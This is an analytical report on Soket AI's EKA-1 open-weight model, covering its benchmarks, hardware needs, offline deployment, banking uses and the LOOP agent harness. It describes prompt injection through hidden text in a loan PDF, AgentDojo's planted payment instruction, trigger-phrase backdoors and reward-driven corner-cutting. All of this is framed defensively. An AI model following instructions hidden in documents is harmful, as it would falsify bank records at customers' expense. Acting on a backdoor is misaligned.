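Soket AI points out that EKA-1 trails on IFEval and maths, and that most of its rivals there have had a reinforcement-learning stage while EKA-1 has not. This may explain the gap, because software can easily score a word count or a final number, which makes these skills easier to train with reinforcement learning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that Nemotron 3 Nano's scores on a wide range of reasoning and agentic tests rose steadily during this stage.

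But reinforcement learning mainly improves what the developer rewards. GPT-OSS-20B has also had it, yet scores only 79.5 on IFEval, 7 points above EKA-1 and 15 below Gemma. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes separate training for tool use, coding, reading charts and following instructions. On 100 office tasks from each of six departments, the tool-use training raised the average success rate from about 15 to 27.5 per cent. The gain ranged from 23 points for human-resources tasks to 5 for customer support, and the customer-support gain was within the margin of error. Soket could therefore finish its reinforcement learning and still be behind on IFEval if the training doesn't include enough instructions like those IFEval tests.

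The missing reinforcement learning stage explains some of the other gaps less well. It should matter less on MMLU-Redux, where EKA-1 is 11 points behind Qwen3.8-27B, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to work through physics or maths questions more carefully, but it does little to supply facts the model never learned. The missing stage also doesn't explain why GLM-4.7-Flash scores below EKA-1 on both maths tests, since GLM is a reasoning model too.

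Soket will not know how much EKA-1 gains until it tests the finished version. Adding the rivals' lead to EKA-1's present scores would not give a reliable estimate, because the rivals also differ in their training data and in how much computation they use per token.

### What newer tests measure

The problems in all nine tests except IFEval date from 2021 or earlier, when they were hard for language models. Seven of the eight models now score between 92 and 95.1 per cent on GSM8K. Scores this close to the maximum barely separate a strong model from a very strong one, and a handful of questions with wrong or ambiguous reference answers can change the ranking.

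Song and Zheng's results show how much these scores can understate the differences between models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is about 12 points ahead of GLM-4.7-Flash on HumanEval+. On recent LiveCodeBench problems it scores 71.9 to GLM-4.7-Flash's 37.4, and on the 2026 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, it scores 76.3 to 31.7.

In Soket's comparison, two of EKA-1's rivals, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer, score within about a point of each other on GSM8K, MATH-500 and IFEval. Alibaba's Qwen team compares them on newer tests and finds much larger differences. On Terminal Bench 2.1, where a model completes tasks on a computer's command line, Qwen3.8-27B scores 73.0 and Muse Glimmer scores 51.7. On SWE-bench Pro, where a model fixes problems in real software projects, they score 61.7 and 51.2. These figures come from Alibaba, which developed Qwen3.8-27B, but Meta reports the same two scores for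 Muse Glimmer.

The newer tests are also closer to the work Soket has in mind for EKA-1. To repair a program with hundreds of files, a model has to find the fault, edit several files and run the tests. Writing one short function, as in HumanEval, is a small part of that work, so EKA-1's HumanEval score is a poor guide to how well it would do the whole job. Soket has not yet published results from agentic tests.

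Neither Alibaba nor Meta includes any of the nine tests in the benchmark tables on its model's page, so anyone comparing EKA-1 with these two models has to rely on Soket's numbers for both sides. Comparing EKA-1 with the leading closed models is harder still. Alibaba's table includes one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from earlier in 2026, but only on tests missing from Soket's headline comparison. Qwen3.8-27B beats Claude by 17 points on IFBench, a newer test of following instructions, and loses by 9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Because these results are so mixed, EKA-1's scores relative to Qwen3.8-27B are not a sound basis for estimating how it compares with Claude.

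No independent evaluation of EKA-1 seems to have appeared in the first days after Soket published the weights on 1 December 2026. HumanEval would be a good place to start, because it has only 164 short problems and EKA-1 fits on a single H100. An evaluator could run all eight models through the same test software and then read the failed answers, which should quickly show how many of Gemma's 107 failures were correct programs marked wrong.

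## Running EKA-1 offline and the independence it gives

An organisation can run EKA-1 offline on a single server GPU, and a compressed version probably runs on a well-equipped laptop. The organisation's data then stays in the building, and no supplier can switch the model off. But any open-weight model offers the same advantages, including American and Chinese ones that score higher than EKA-1, so they aren't reasons to choose an Indian model in particular.

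### Memory for the parameters

To find how much memory a model's parameters need, multiply their number by the bits per parameter and divide by eight, the number of bits in a byte. At 16 bits, the usual precision for published weights, EKA-1 needs:

$$26.3 \times 10^9 \times \frac{16}{8} = 52.6 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} \approx 53 \text{ GB}$$

The weights shrink to 26 GB at 8 bits and 13 GB at 4 bits. Each conversation needs at most about 0.26 GiB more for its cache and Mamba state, so one 80 GB H100 can hold the 16-bit model and dozens of long conversations.

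The 3.6 billion active parameters would take up only 7 GB at 16 bits, but a machine with 7 GB of free memory can't run EKA-1 properly, because the next token may need any of the experts. A program could leave the experts on a solid-state drive and load them as needed, but a fast laptop drive reads about 7 GB a second, so the model would generate only about one token a second.

Quantization stores parameters at lower precision. A typical 4-bit method takes a group of 32 parameters, picks a step size for the group, and stores each parameter as a whole number of steps from −8 to 7. With a step of 0.01, for example, a parameter of 0.0437 becomes 4 steps, and the model then calculates with 0.04. At 8 bits there are 256 levels instead of 16, so the rounding errors are about a sixteenth as large. Storing each group's step size takes another 16 bits, or half a bit per parameter, which brings a 4-bit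 EKA-1 to about 15 GB.

### The 25 GB version

中财网 reports that EKA-1 is 25 GB and can run on a MacBook with an M3 chip. This is almost certainly an 8-bit version, because the 26.3 billion bytes come to 24.5 GiB, which many programs label "GB", and the step sizes would bring the total to about 25.

The 8-bit version of EKA-1 needs one of the more expensive M3 MacBooks, with an M3 Pro or M3 Max chip and at least 36 GB of memory. MacBooks with the standard M3 chip have at most 24 GB, which is too little even before counting the operating system. A 4-bit version would fit on a 24 GB laptop.

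The Chinese item seems to summarise an interview with one of Soket's founders. It includes no test scores for the compressed model, so it is unknown how much accuracy EKA-1 loses when compressed.

Results for other models suggest that the loss at 8 bits is small. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which is about the same size as EKA-1, scored 92.7 per cent on HumanEval+ in Jha's 8-bit tests. *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2* describes a much more heavily compressed model, averaging 2.47 bits per parameter, with 10.15 GB of weights. In its makers' tests, it was ahead of an 8-bit version of the same model on commonsense reasoning, one question behind on GPQA-Diamond (198 hard science questions) and slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench, by less than that test's normal variation.

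These results may not carry over to EKA-1 in Indian languages. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, without experts. Many compression methods run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors matter most. In EKA-1, each expert would process only about 5 per cent of that text. If the sample is mostly English, experts that specialise in Odia or Tamil would process very little text. A bank that plans to use a 4-bit version should test it in its customers' languages first.

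### Speed with 100 users

Soket AI measured EKA-1's speed with 100 simultaneous requests in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. In the main test, prompts were about 1,000 tokens long and outputs ranged from 1K to 64K tokens. Each output token took 23 per cent longer on average for 64K outputs than for 1K outputs. At 64K, EKA-1 produced more total tokens per second than any other model in the test. The table shows its lead over two of those models.

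| EKA-1's throughput at 64K tokens, relative to | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 3.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

Soket ran these tests on a checkpoint from before the end of post-training. Speed depends almost entirely on the network's architecture, which further training doesn't change, so this should have little effect on the results, though it would be a serious weakness in an accuracy test. Most of the models ran at 16 bits. GPT-OSS-20B ran with the 4-bit weights that OpenAI publishes, which should have made it faster, but EKA-1 was still faster.

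The two results for Nemotron 3 Nano are far apart for models with such similar layouts. A rough count of memory traffic suggests which result is more reliable. At each step, the GPU produces one token for each of the 100 requests. If every token picks 6 of 128 experts, a given expert has less than a 1 per cent chance of going unused, so the GPU must read nearly all the parameters. It also reads and rewrites 100 Mamba states and reads 100 attention caches, which are on average about half full over a 64K output.

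| Memory traffic per step (GB) | EKA-1 | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 52.6 | 63.2 |
| Mamba states | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Attention caches | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Total | 70.4 | 88.8 |

If memory traffic limits speed, EKA-1 should be about 1.26 times as fast as Nano, close to the vLLM result. Its lead is larger in SGLang, probably because SGLang runs Nano inefficiently, which an update could fix. The same method gives 58 GB of memory traffic per step for EKA-1 with 1K outputs, so going to 64K should slow it by 21 per cent. Soket measured 23 per cent, so its speed results look sound.

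### Speed for one user

EKA-1 is unlikely to be three times as fast as Sarvam-30B for a single user on one machine. Much of its advantage in the test came from each of its 100 caches being smaller than Sarvam-30B's. With one user, the GPU spends most of its time reading the active parameters, and even a full 64K cache adds only 3 or 4 per cent to that.

A single user gains more from the small number of active parameters. Dividing a machine's memory speed by the gigabytes it must read per token gives an upper limit on tokens per second. The next table compares EKA-1 with Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model of about the same size. The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer from NVIDIA.

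| Machine | Memory speed (GB/s) | Precision | EKA-1 limit (tokens/s) | Qwen3.8-27B limit (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook with M3 Pro, 36 GB | 150 | 8-bit | 42 | 6 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 273 | 8-bit | 76 | 10 |
| H100 server GPU, 80 GB | 3,350 | 16-bit | 465 | 62 |

Actual speeds will be lower, sometimes by half or more, but the ratio between the models should roughly hold. People read at about five words a second, so EKA-1 should feel comfortable on a laptop where Qwen3.8-27B would feel slow. Other sparse models such as Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Nemotron 3 Nano have about as many active parameters as EKA-1 and should be about as fast.

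EKA-1's advantage over other sparse models also depends on the kind of work. Soket's headline test uses short prompts and very long outputs, which suits a model that reasons at length or works through a long task. Ordinary customer service tends to have longer prompts and short outputs. In its account of speeding up Sarvam's models, NVIDIA says the two companies based their test traffic on an average of 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens. With such short conversations, the caches are small and EKA-1's advantage would mostly disappear. Soket also tested prompts of up to 64K tokens with 1K tokens of output, and those results are a better guide for an organisation that wants short answers about long documents.

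### Installing the model behind an air gap

EKA-1 can run on an organisation's own premises, in a private cloud or in an air-gapped environment, according to an ANI report carried by Webindia123. These settings differ in how isolated they are. A server on the premises may still have an internet connection, and an outside company may operate a private cloud. An air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks, so staff have to bring in every file themselves.

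The first part of the installation is much the same for any open-weight model:

1. On a connected computer, staff download one fixed version of the model from Soket's Hugging Face page, including the weights, the tokenizer and the settings files. They also download the serving program, everything it depends on and the GPU drivers. They should run the whole set once with the network cable unplugged, because a missing file is much easier to fetch at this stage. EKA-1's combination of layers is unusual, so they also need a version of vLLM or SGLang that supports it.
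2. They verify the files by computing a hash of each one, a short code that changes if even a single bit of the file does, and comparing it with the published hash. A match shows that the copy is identical to what Soket uploaded, but it can't show that the upload was harmless. The file format matters as well. A safetensors file holds only numbers and labels, while older formats can run hidden code when a program opens them. Any Python code that comes with the model needs a human reviewer.
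3. They carry the files across on an approved drive, or send them through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Inside, they scan the files and compute the hashes again.
4. They start the serving program, which loads the weights into GPU memory and waits for requests on the internal network. They also set its libraries to offline mode, since these may otherwise try to contact Hugging Face.

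Employees then need a way to reach the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, describes a set-up in which Open WebUI, a chat page that an organisation hosts itself, connects to vLLM. vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a bank can often move existing software to a local model by changing little more than the address it sends requests to. AWS's set-up first copies the weights from Hugging Face to Amazon's storage, but behind an air gap a local disk would hold them instead. OpenZeka has a tutorial for running the same two programs on a DGX Spark. It uses an 8-bit Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so EKA-1 should fit on that machine easily, even at 16 bits.

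EKA-1 has no information about an organisation's own files. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. Staff have to transfer the second model to the offline system too, and it has to work well in the languages of the documents. If the second model handles Marathi badly, EKA-1 will get the wrong passages, even if EKA-1 handles Marathi well.

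Many of these prompts begin with the same long instructions. NVIDIA explains that SGLang stores its cache as a tree so that requests with the same opening text can share the cached computation. For EKA-1, SGLang would also have to save the Mamba state at the point where the shared text ends.

Tools need more care than documents. Before employees can use a harness such as Soket's LOOP behind the air gap, the organisation must supply local versions of any tools that normally use the internet, such as web search or a public code library. It should also run code the model writes in a sandbox, an environment with no access to other systems, and give each tool only the permissions it needs.

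Updates go through the same steps by hand. Before switching to a new version, staff should test it on a fixed set of their own questions, because a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular task. They should keep the old version in case they need to return to it. The serving software needs updates too, and an air-gapped system may run for weeks with a security flaw that connected users have already fixed.

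### What an air gap protects

In November, Hindustan Times presented the ability to run air-gapped as the main feature of the government-backed models. For an organisation with confidential records, this is an advantage over a hosted service because prompts and documents stay on its own machines. Attackers on the internet can't reach the system directly, and the developer can't withdraw the model, raise its price or change it without notice. A fixed model also helps with audits, since a bank can rerun a disputed case a year later on the same weights.

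Running EKA-1 offline does not improve its answers, and it gets about one question in five wrong on MMLU-Redux. Hosted services usually have filters and staff who watch for misuse. An organisation that runs the model itself has to provide these, and Soket has not yet published safety results that would help the organisation decide how much filtering and monitoring it needs.

Insiders are also a risk, and a careless installation can increase it. If the document search ignores file permissions, a clerk who isn't allowed to open the board's minutes can still get an accurate summary of them from the assistant. An organisation that fine-tunes EKA-1 on confidential text should guard the new weights as closely as the text, because models can reproduce passages from their training data.

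Malicious documents can come in through ordinary work. In an attack called prompt injection, a loan applicant might submit a PDF with hidden white-on-white text instructing the model to record the applicant's income as verified. The model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's document as one sequence of tokens, and developers have no way to guarantee that it will never follow instructions in the document. An air gap would stop the model from sending customer records to an outside address, but it would not prevent a false entry in the bank's own loan system. Requiring human approval for important actions is a better defence.

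Staff carry in every update to EKA-1, and these files can be dangerous too. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably got into an isolated plant on a USB drive.

EKA-1's training data also goes out of date. If a tax rate or central-bank rule changes after Soket collected the data, somebody has to add the new text to the document store for the model to use it. If the search then misses that text, the model may present the old rule as current. A connected assistant has the same weakness, but it can search the web.

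### The case for an Indian model

Customers can quickly lose access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers could have moved to another model in the meantime. But a company can do little to prepare for a foreign government's decision about its supplier, and a longer withdrawal could seriously damage a bank or ministry that had built its daily work around one model.

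This is a good argument for keeping a working model on site, but a weaker one for choosing EKA-1, because a downloaded copy of Gemma, Qwen or GPT-OSS would also have kept running. Gemma-4-26B-A4B needs about the same memory as EKA-1. Sarvam AI, another Indian company, offers the weights of its 30B and 105B models on AIKosh and Hugging Face and supports running them locally in vLLM and SGLang.

Local control doesn't require a model built in India. Sarvam announced in November that it would run open-weight models, including several from China, for customers. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that people may fairly ask why a company with government-supported GPUs is building a business on foreign models, but they think the policy that led Sarvam to this choice matters more. They judge India's AI policy by how deep an industry it creates,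 including companies that run models as well as companies that build them. By that standard, a service in India that runs a Chinese model on local machines also contributes to independence.

The remaining arguments for a domestic model concern languages, provenance and the ability to train a successor.

The language argument is weaker than it sounds. EKA-1's tokenizer is very efficient in Indian languages, which makes answers faster on the same hardware, but Gemma scores about 20 points higher on MILU, the test of knowledge in Indian languages. Foreign companies are also investing heavily in these languages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes 2.83 trillion tokens of generated text in 22 Indian languages, including about 225 billion in Latin letters and 327 billion in ten languages with fewer resources. The 2.83 trillion tokens are equal to more than two-fifths of all the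 text Soket used to pretrain EKA-1. India can still expect a domestic developer to keep working on a language such as Bodo or Santali when there is little money in it, but EKA-1 has no published scores in either language on Soket's two Indian-language tests.

A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and then, for example, write insecure code. Users can't reliably find such a backdoor by inspecting the weights, so it matters who made the model and from what. Soket is an Indian company, subject to Indian courts and dependent on the Indian government's goodwill, which is a reason to trust it. But that doesn't let anyone check the model, because the release doesn't include the full training corpus and code. NVIDIA has published much of the data and the training method for its American model, Nemotron 3 Nano, so outsiders can examine that model's training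 more closely than EKA-1's.

The strongest argument for EKA-1 is that Soket's team now has experience pretraining a model from scratch, which India would need if foreign developers stopped publishing new weights. Those developers can't take back the weights they have already published, so an organisation with an old Gemma or Qwen could go on fine-tuning it, but the model would fall further behind each year. Upperwal similarly argued in Business Standard that a country that wants to stay independent must be able to develop AI itself and keep it under its own control. This matters much more to the government than to an individual bank, which would reasonably choose whichever locally run model does its work best. It is therefore a better reason to fund Soket than to require organisations to use EKA-1.

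### Dependence on NVIDIA

Soket trained EKA-1 on NVIDIA chips, which are subject to the same kind of American export controls as Anthropic's models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before it took effect. Switching suppliers would not necessarily avoid these controls. ZenteiQ, the other company in the November announcement, trained its Dhīr models on chips from Google, which is also American.

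The dependence can extend well beyond the chips. According to an NVIDIA customer page, Sarvam used NVIDIA's networking equipment, software libraries and Nemotron datasets as well as its H100s. The mention of datasets is hard to reconcile with the statement by Sarvam's chief executive that Sarvam built everything with "no data dependency", though NVIDIA may mean data for a different model or a later stage of training. Soket also relies on NVIDIA for more than hardware, since EKA-1's layout closely follows that of Nemotron 3 Nano.

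A chip embargo would take effect much more slowly than the withdrawal of a hosted model. GPUs already in India would keep running, and an organisation needs only one to serve EKA-1. It could keep running the model for years, with some trouble over spare parts and software updates. Training is much more vulnerable to an embargo. Training EKA-1 took 896 H100s about five weeks, and larger successors will need more computing power, probably on newer chips that India would still have to import.

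## Intended uses in banking, cybersecurity, defence and government

Soket is aiming EKA-1 at organisations that hold confidential data and face serious consequences for mistakes, above all banks. Banking is the only sector in which it has a named partner and a list of tasks. On 1 December, 中财网 reported a founder as saying that Soket was working with defence, banking and fintech organisations but had no paying customers yet. The report is a secondhand summary in Chinese and does not name the organisations.

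| Sector | Who named it | Tasks described | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and financial services | Upperwal in November, Soket in December | Identity checks, onboarding, collections, compliance, fraud detection | Planned joint work with Pennant Technologies |
| Cybersecurity | Upperwal and MeitY in November, Soket in December | None | None |
| Defence | Soket in December | None | Work with unnamed organisations |
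| Government | MeitY, for EKA-1 and Dhīr together | None | None |
| IT and legal services | Soket in December | None | None |

In a December statement reported by Evertiq, Soket grouped its sectors under the heading "critical information infrastructure". In India's Information Technology Act, that term means computer systems whose loss would seriously damage national security, the economy, public health or safety. Soket is probably using the term loosely, since the definition covers a payment network but not most legal work.

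### Banking

In November, Upperwal said Soket had tailored the model to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity, according to IANS. Soket has published little evidence of this. None of the 11 benchmarks in its headline comparison tests banking or security, and the training sources it lists are general ones such as web pages, code and books.

The plans of its banking partner also suggest that EKA-1 is a general model. Pennant Technologies, a Hyderabad company that makes software for banks and lenders, announced a $2 million investment in Soket on 18 November, in a press release reproduced as Business Standard's *Pennant Technologies Invests USD 2 Million in Soket AI* (2026). The two companies intend to develop banking-specific language models together, which would hardly be necessary if EKA-1 already were one. They also plan agents for five jobs:

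- KYC ("know your customer"), the identity checks that banks must make
- onboarding new customers
- collecting overdue loans
- compliance
- fraud detection

Pennant will help develop and evaluate Soket's models, harness and inference runtime (the software that runs the model), and aims to use them in its own banking agents and document processing. It did not report that any bank was using EKA-1.

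Pennant's founders said the reason to run a model locally is control. Rama Raju, the chief executive, argues that banks and other regulated firms need Indian models that they can host themselves and govern by their own rules. This is sensible, but Pennant and the lender Bajaj Finance now each own part of Soket. Either company's adoption of EKA-1 would therefore be weaker evidence of the model's quality than a purchase by a bank with no stake in Soket.

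KYC and onboarding suit a language model well because they involve reading documents in many formats and languages. Fraud detection suits one less well. India's UPI payment network handled about 20 billion payments in August 2025, or some 7,500 a second, and banks screen payments with much smaller statistical models that return results in milliseconds. EKA-1 would be more useful afterwards, for reading a customer's complaint and drafting the investigator's report.

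Debt collection carries the most risk for customers. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, bars lenders from phoning borrowers about overdue loans before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m. A bank should enforce a limit like this with ordinary software that blocks the call, because a model may break the rule even when its instructions include it.

### Cybersecurity

Indian banks want better defences against cyber threats. On the day MeitY announced EKA-1, State Bank of India chairman Challa Sreenivasulu Setty said the bank was exploring AI against new digital threats, according to IANS's *SBI working on AI-led defences against emerging cyber threats* (2026). The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre has since warned that criminals are increasingly exploiting flaws in banking systems and in the interfaces that connect payment software, according to The New Indian Express's *AI agents raise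 alarm over country’s banking security* (2026). Neither statement is evidence of interest in EKA-1 itself.

Soket has not said which security tasks it has in mind. Likely ones are sorting alerts, summarising logs, explaining suspicious code and finding flaws in a bank's own programs. An attacker could use logs and source code to find a way in, so running the model locally makes all of these tasks safer. A local model also keeps working if the security team cuts the internet connection during an attack.

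Suppose a bank gets 10,000 security alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks, and a model classifies 95 per cent of both kinds correctly. It flags 9 or 10 real attacks along with about 500 false alarms, so only one flagged alert in 54 is real. It also misses one real attack every two days on average. Analysts would have about 509 alerts to read instead of 10,000, but the model would not be accurate enough to close alerts safely without other checks.

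EKA-1's high HumanEval score says little about any of this, because that test involves only writing short functions.

### Defence, government and the other sectors

Defence appears in Soket's December statement but not in Upperwal's November one. Defence has the strongest case for running the model locally, because armed forces keep classified networks separate from the internet and could not use a hosted model on them. In October 2024, India's military published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, based on the principles of reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Soket has not said whether its defence work involves translation, document search, software or something closer to combat, and these would need very different tests.

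The evidence that EKA-1 is intended for government use comes from MeitY's general remarks about EKA-1 and Dhīr. Krishnan expected such models to raise productivity in government and elsewhere, but did not name a department or a task. A more specific passage in the same official statement covers services for citizens, document-based automation and places with poor connectivity, but as IANS reported it, that passage describes ZenteiQ's Dhīr models, which are small enough to run on a phone. EKA-1 could answer questions about a welfare scheme from a server in a government office, but nobody has announced such a plan.

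Soket has named IT and legal services as sectors for EKA-1 but hasn't described specific uses in either. In March, when the model under discussion had 120 billion parameters, Financial Express reported interest from IT firms. Lawyers have good reason to keep clients' papers on their own machines, but they also need a model that doesn't invent court judgments, and Soket has yet to report how often EKA-1 makes things up.

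### How LOOP turns the model into an agent

EKA-1 can only produce text, so it needs a harness such as LOOP to act on anything. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it takes. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to open page 31 of a file. The harness checks the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

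*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a second loop around this one. Work waits in a queue, a machine attempts it and stops, and the harness decides whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the harness may continue the session, start a fresh one with different context or pass the task to another machine. Ronacher, a programmer, has had little success with this method for important code, partly because Ronacher wants to be able to explain such code without asking a machine. A credit officer who has to justify a refusal to a customer also needs to be able to explain the decision without asking a machine.

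In its statement, Soket calls LOOP a harness "trained for long-running agentic tasks". "Trained" is an odd word here because a harness is normally ordinary software with nothing to train. Pennant's press release uses "designed", which makes more sense, but Soket may mean that it is training its models to work inside LOOP.

EKA-1 can handle about 64,000 tokens at once, and a long task involving a loan file, a policy and the results of 30 tool calls can easily exceed that. Harnesses usually handle this with compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. If the summary leaves out a debt mentioned on page 31, the model can no longer take it into account. Wang and Akella (2026), in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, show that the timing of compaction also matters. When they had Claude Opus 5.5 build a social-media server within a limit of 100,000 tokens, the timing determined whether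 it finished. They ran each set-up only once, so the result is mainly an illustration.

EKA-1's architecture suits this kind of work because it makes long outputs cheaper to generate. Soket AI points out that harnesses often sample several answers, check them and retry, which multiplies the tokens needed for each task. For example, five attempts of 20,000 tokens each use 100,000 tokens to produce one result. The architecture lowers the cost of failed attempts but does not make them less frequent.

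A bank would have to examine the harness as carefully as the model. Harnesses handle permissions and isolate the code the model runs, and Wang and Akella warn that many of these parts are hard to get right and costly to audit. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) compares four open-source harnesses and concludes that the same model becomes a completely different agent in each. Testing EKA-1 in another harness would therefore not be enough to establish how it behaves in LOOP. One of the four harnesses, Hermes, feeds skills back into its memory. This is useful for a personal assistant, but a bank would need to make sure that nothing from one customer's file could appear in another's.

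The other way to build on Soket's models is Soket Console, the company's developer platform. Soket has described it only in general terms, but most such platforms are hosted services. If Console is too, it would be convenient for trying out EKA-1, but a bank that sent customer records through it would lose the main benefit of running the model locally.

### The claim that EKA-1 is the first of its kind

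Business Standard was wrong to call EKA-1 the first model of its kind to complete whole tasks. Ronacher wrote in June 2026 that the loop of a model calling tools, reading files and running tests had long been familiar. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door* (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own open-source harness in August. Two of the models in Soket's own comparison, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer, already have published scores on agentic tests, but EKA-1 does not. Evertiq's account of the same press release describes EKA-1 as an agentic model without calling it the first.

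### A loan check, step by step

Suppose a bank uses EKA-1 to check home-loan applications against its lending policy. One applicant wants 4 million rupees over 20 years at 9 per cent interest and takes home 90,000 rupees a month. The policy caps total loan payments at half of take-home pay.

1. **Planning.** The harness supplies the policy and the task. The model lists what it needs: income, existing debts, the new monthly payment and the limit. If it forgets the debts here, every later step may look correct and the answer will still be wrong.
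2. **Reading.** The model asks for payslips and bank statements, and the harness returns their text. A blurred scan can turn 90,000 into 99,000. A dishonest applicant can also hide instructions to the model in a document.
3. **Extracting.** The model finds a car-loan payment of 12,000 rupees in the bank statement, or overlooks it.
4. **Calculating.** The model writes a short program and the harness runs it. The program should use the standard formula below, and the likeliest mistakes are wrong inputs, such as a yearly interest rate where the formula needs a monthly one.
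5. **Comparing.** The model checks the result against the policy. It may have an old version, or miss an exception for certain borrowers.
6. **Drafting.** The model writes a recommendation, giving the page on which it found each figure. The harness saves the draft and stops.

For a loan of $P$ rupees at a monthly interest rate $r$ over $n$ months, the monthly payment is:

$$\frac{P\,r\,(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1} = \frac{4{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0075 \times 1.0075^{240}}{1.0075^{240} - 1} \approx 35{,}989 \text{ rupees}$$

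The applicant's payments, including the car loan, come to 47,989 rupees, or 53 per cent of income, which breaks the policy. Without the loan they come to 40 per cent and the application passes, but the program would run without errors in both cases.

If EKA-1 writes a tool request in the wrong format, the harness can reject it and prompt the model again. This could happen fairly often, since the model broke at least one instruction in 27 per cent of IFEval's prompts. But the harness cannot detect a wrong income figure in a correctly formatted request.

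Small error rates also add up. If each of the first five steps is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in:

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904$$

So out of 1,000 files, about 96 would contain a mistake somewhere.

A credit officer should approve or refuse the loan, and the harness should have no permission to change its status. The officer needs to see the original pages beside the extracted figures, since a fluent summary makes it easy to agree without looking. Comparing the two won't reveal a debt the model overlooked, so staff should also check a random sample of files from scratch. The sample should include files the model recommended refusing, because otherwise the bank would never learn about good applicants it refused on the model's advice.

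Once somebody has confirmed the income and debts, the bank can also replace the model in steps 4 and 5 with ten lines of fixed code that work the same way every time. EKA-1 is most useful in steps 2 and 3, where the documents vary too much for fixed rules.

### The missing agentic and safety tests

Four questions that matter to a bank will remain unanswered until Soket AI finishes reinforcement learning and publishes its promised agentic and safety results.

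An agentic test measures whether a model can use tools reliably. It gives the model a set of tools and a goal, then checks the final state of the system, such as whether the right order was cancelled. Consistency matters as much as the average success rate. A model with a 90 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt will succeed on all eight of eight attempts only 43 per cent of the time.

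Security staff need a model that will explain a piece of malware but won't help a criminal write one. Soket should test both whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones. XSTest, a set of prompts for finding excessive caution, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Both kinds of test should also be run in Indian languages, because a model that learned to refuse mostly in English can be less reliable at it in other languages.

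**Does it resist instructions hidden in documents?** AgentDojo, a test from researchers at ETH Zurich, includes a simulated bank account. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains a planted instruction to send money to someone else. The test measures how often the attack works and how often the agent still completes the user's task, because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing.

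A test such as OpenAI's SimpleQA could measure how often EKA-1 states falsehoods. It uses short factual questions and counts wrong answers separately from cases in which the model declines to answer. For compliance work, declining to answer is much better than guessing. MMLU-Redux can't show this difference because it is multiple choice.

Soket has some reason to wait for the finished model before reporting safety results. Reinforcement learning changes how a model behaves, and rewarding it for completing tasks can make it more willing to cut corners, so results from the current version might not hold for the next. But Soket has already published the current version, and the promised results will describe a different model. An organisation that wants to use EKA-1 should either test the current version itself or wait for the new weights.

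### What Indian regulators expect

Since 2018, the RBI has required companies to store payment data only in India, except for some data on cross-border payments. A foreign company's hosted model could comply from a data centre in Mumbai, so the rule favours local operation less than it might seem to. Under the RBI's 2023 directions on outsourcing IT services, a bank stays responsible for work it hands to a supplier, must be able to audit that supplier and needs an exit plan. A bank that runs EKA-1 itself avoids some of these obligations, but they apply if another company operates the system for it.

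On AI specifically, an RBI committee published its *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025. It surveyed 612 financial institutions and found that only about a fifth were using or developing AI. Its 26 recommendations include:

- an AI policy approved by the institution's board
- an inventory of the AI systems in use
- red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail
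- human oversight of autonomous systems, particularly where the risk is medium or high

The committee also recommended developing Indian AI models for the financial sector as a public good, which is close to what Soket and Pennant plan. Its recommendations do not bind a bank until the RBI turns them into directions, but they show what an inspector might ask about the loan check. A bank using EKA-1 today would have to produce most of the test evidence itself.

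The securities regulator, SEBI, has gone further for the firms it supervises. Under rules it adopted in February 2025, a firm that uses AI is solely responsible for the security of investors' data and for the output it relies on, whether it built the tool or bought it. A stockbroker using EKA-1 would therefore be responsible for relying on bad advice from the model, even though Soket built it.

CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, has required organisations since 2022 to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. The list includes attacks on AI systems, so it could well cover a successful attack through a hidden instruction in a loan document. Organisations must also keep system logs for 180 days. An agent's log would need to record every tool request, its result and who approved it. DeepSeek's harness has an append-only log, which lets software add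 entries but not change earlier ones, and a bank should check whether LOOP has one too.

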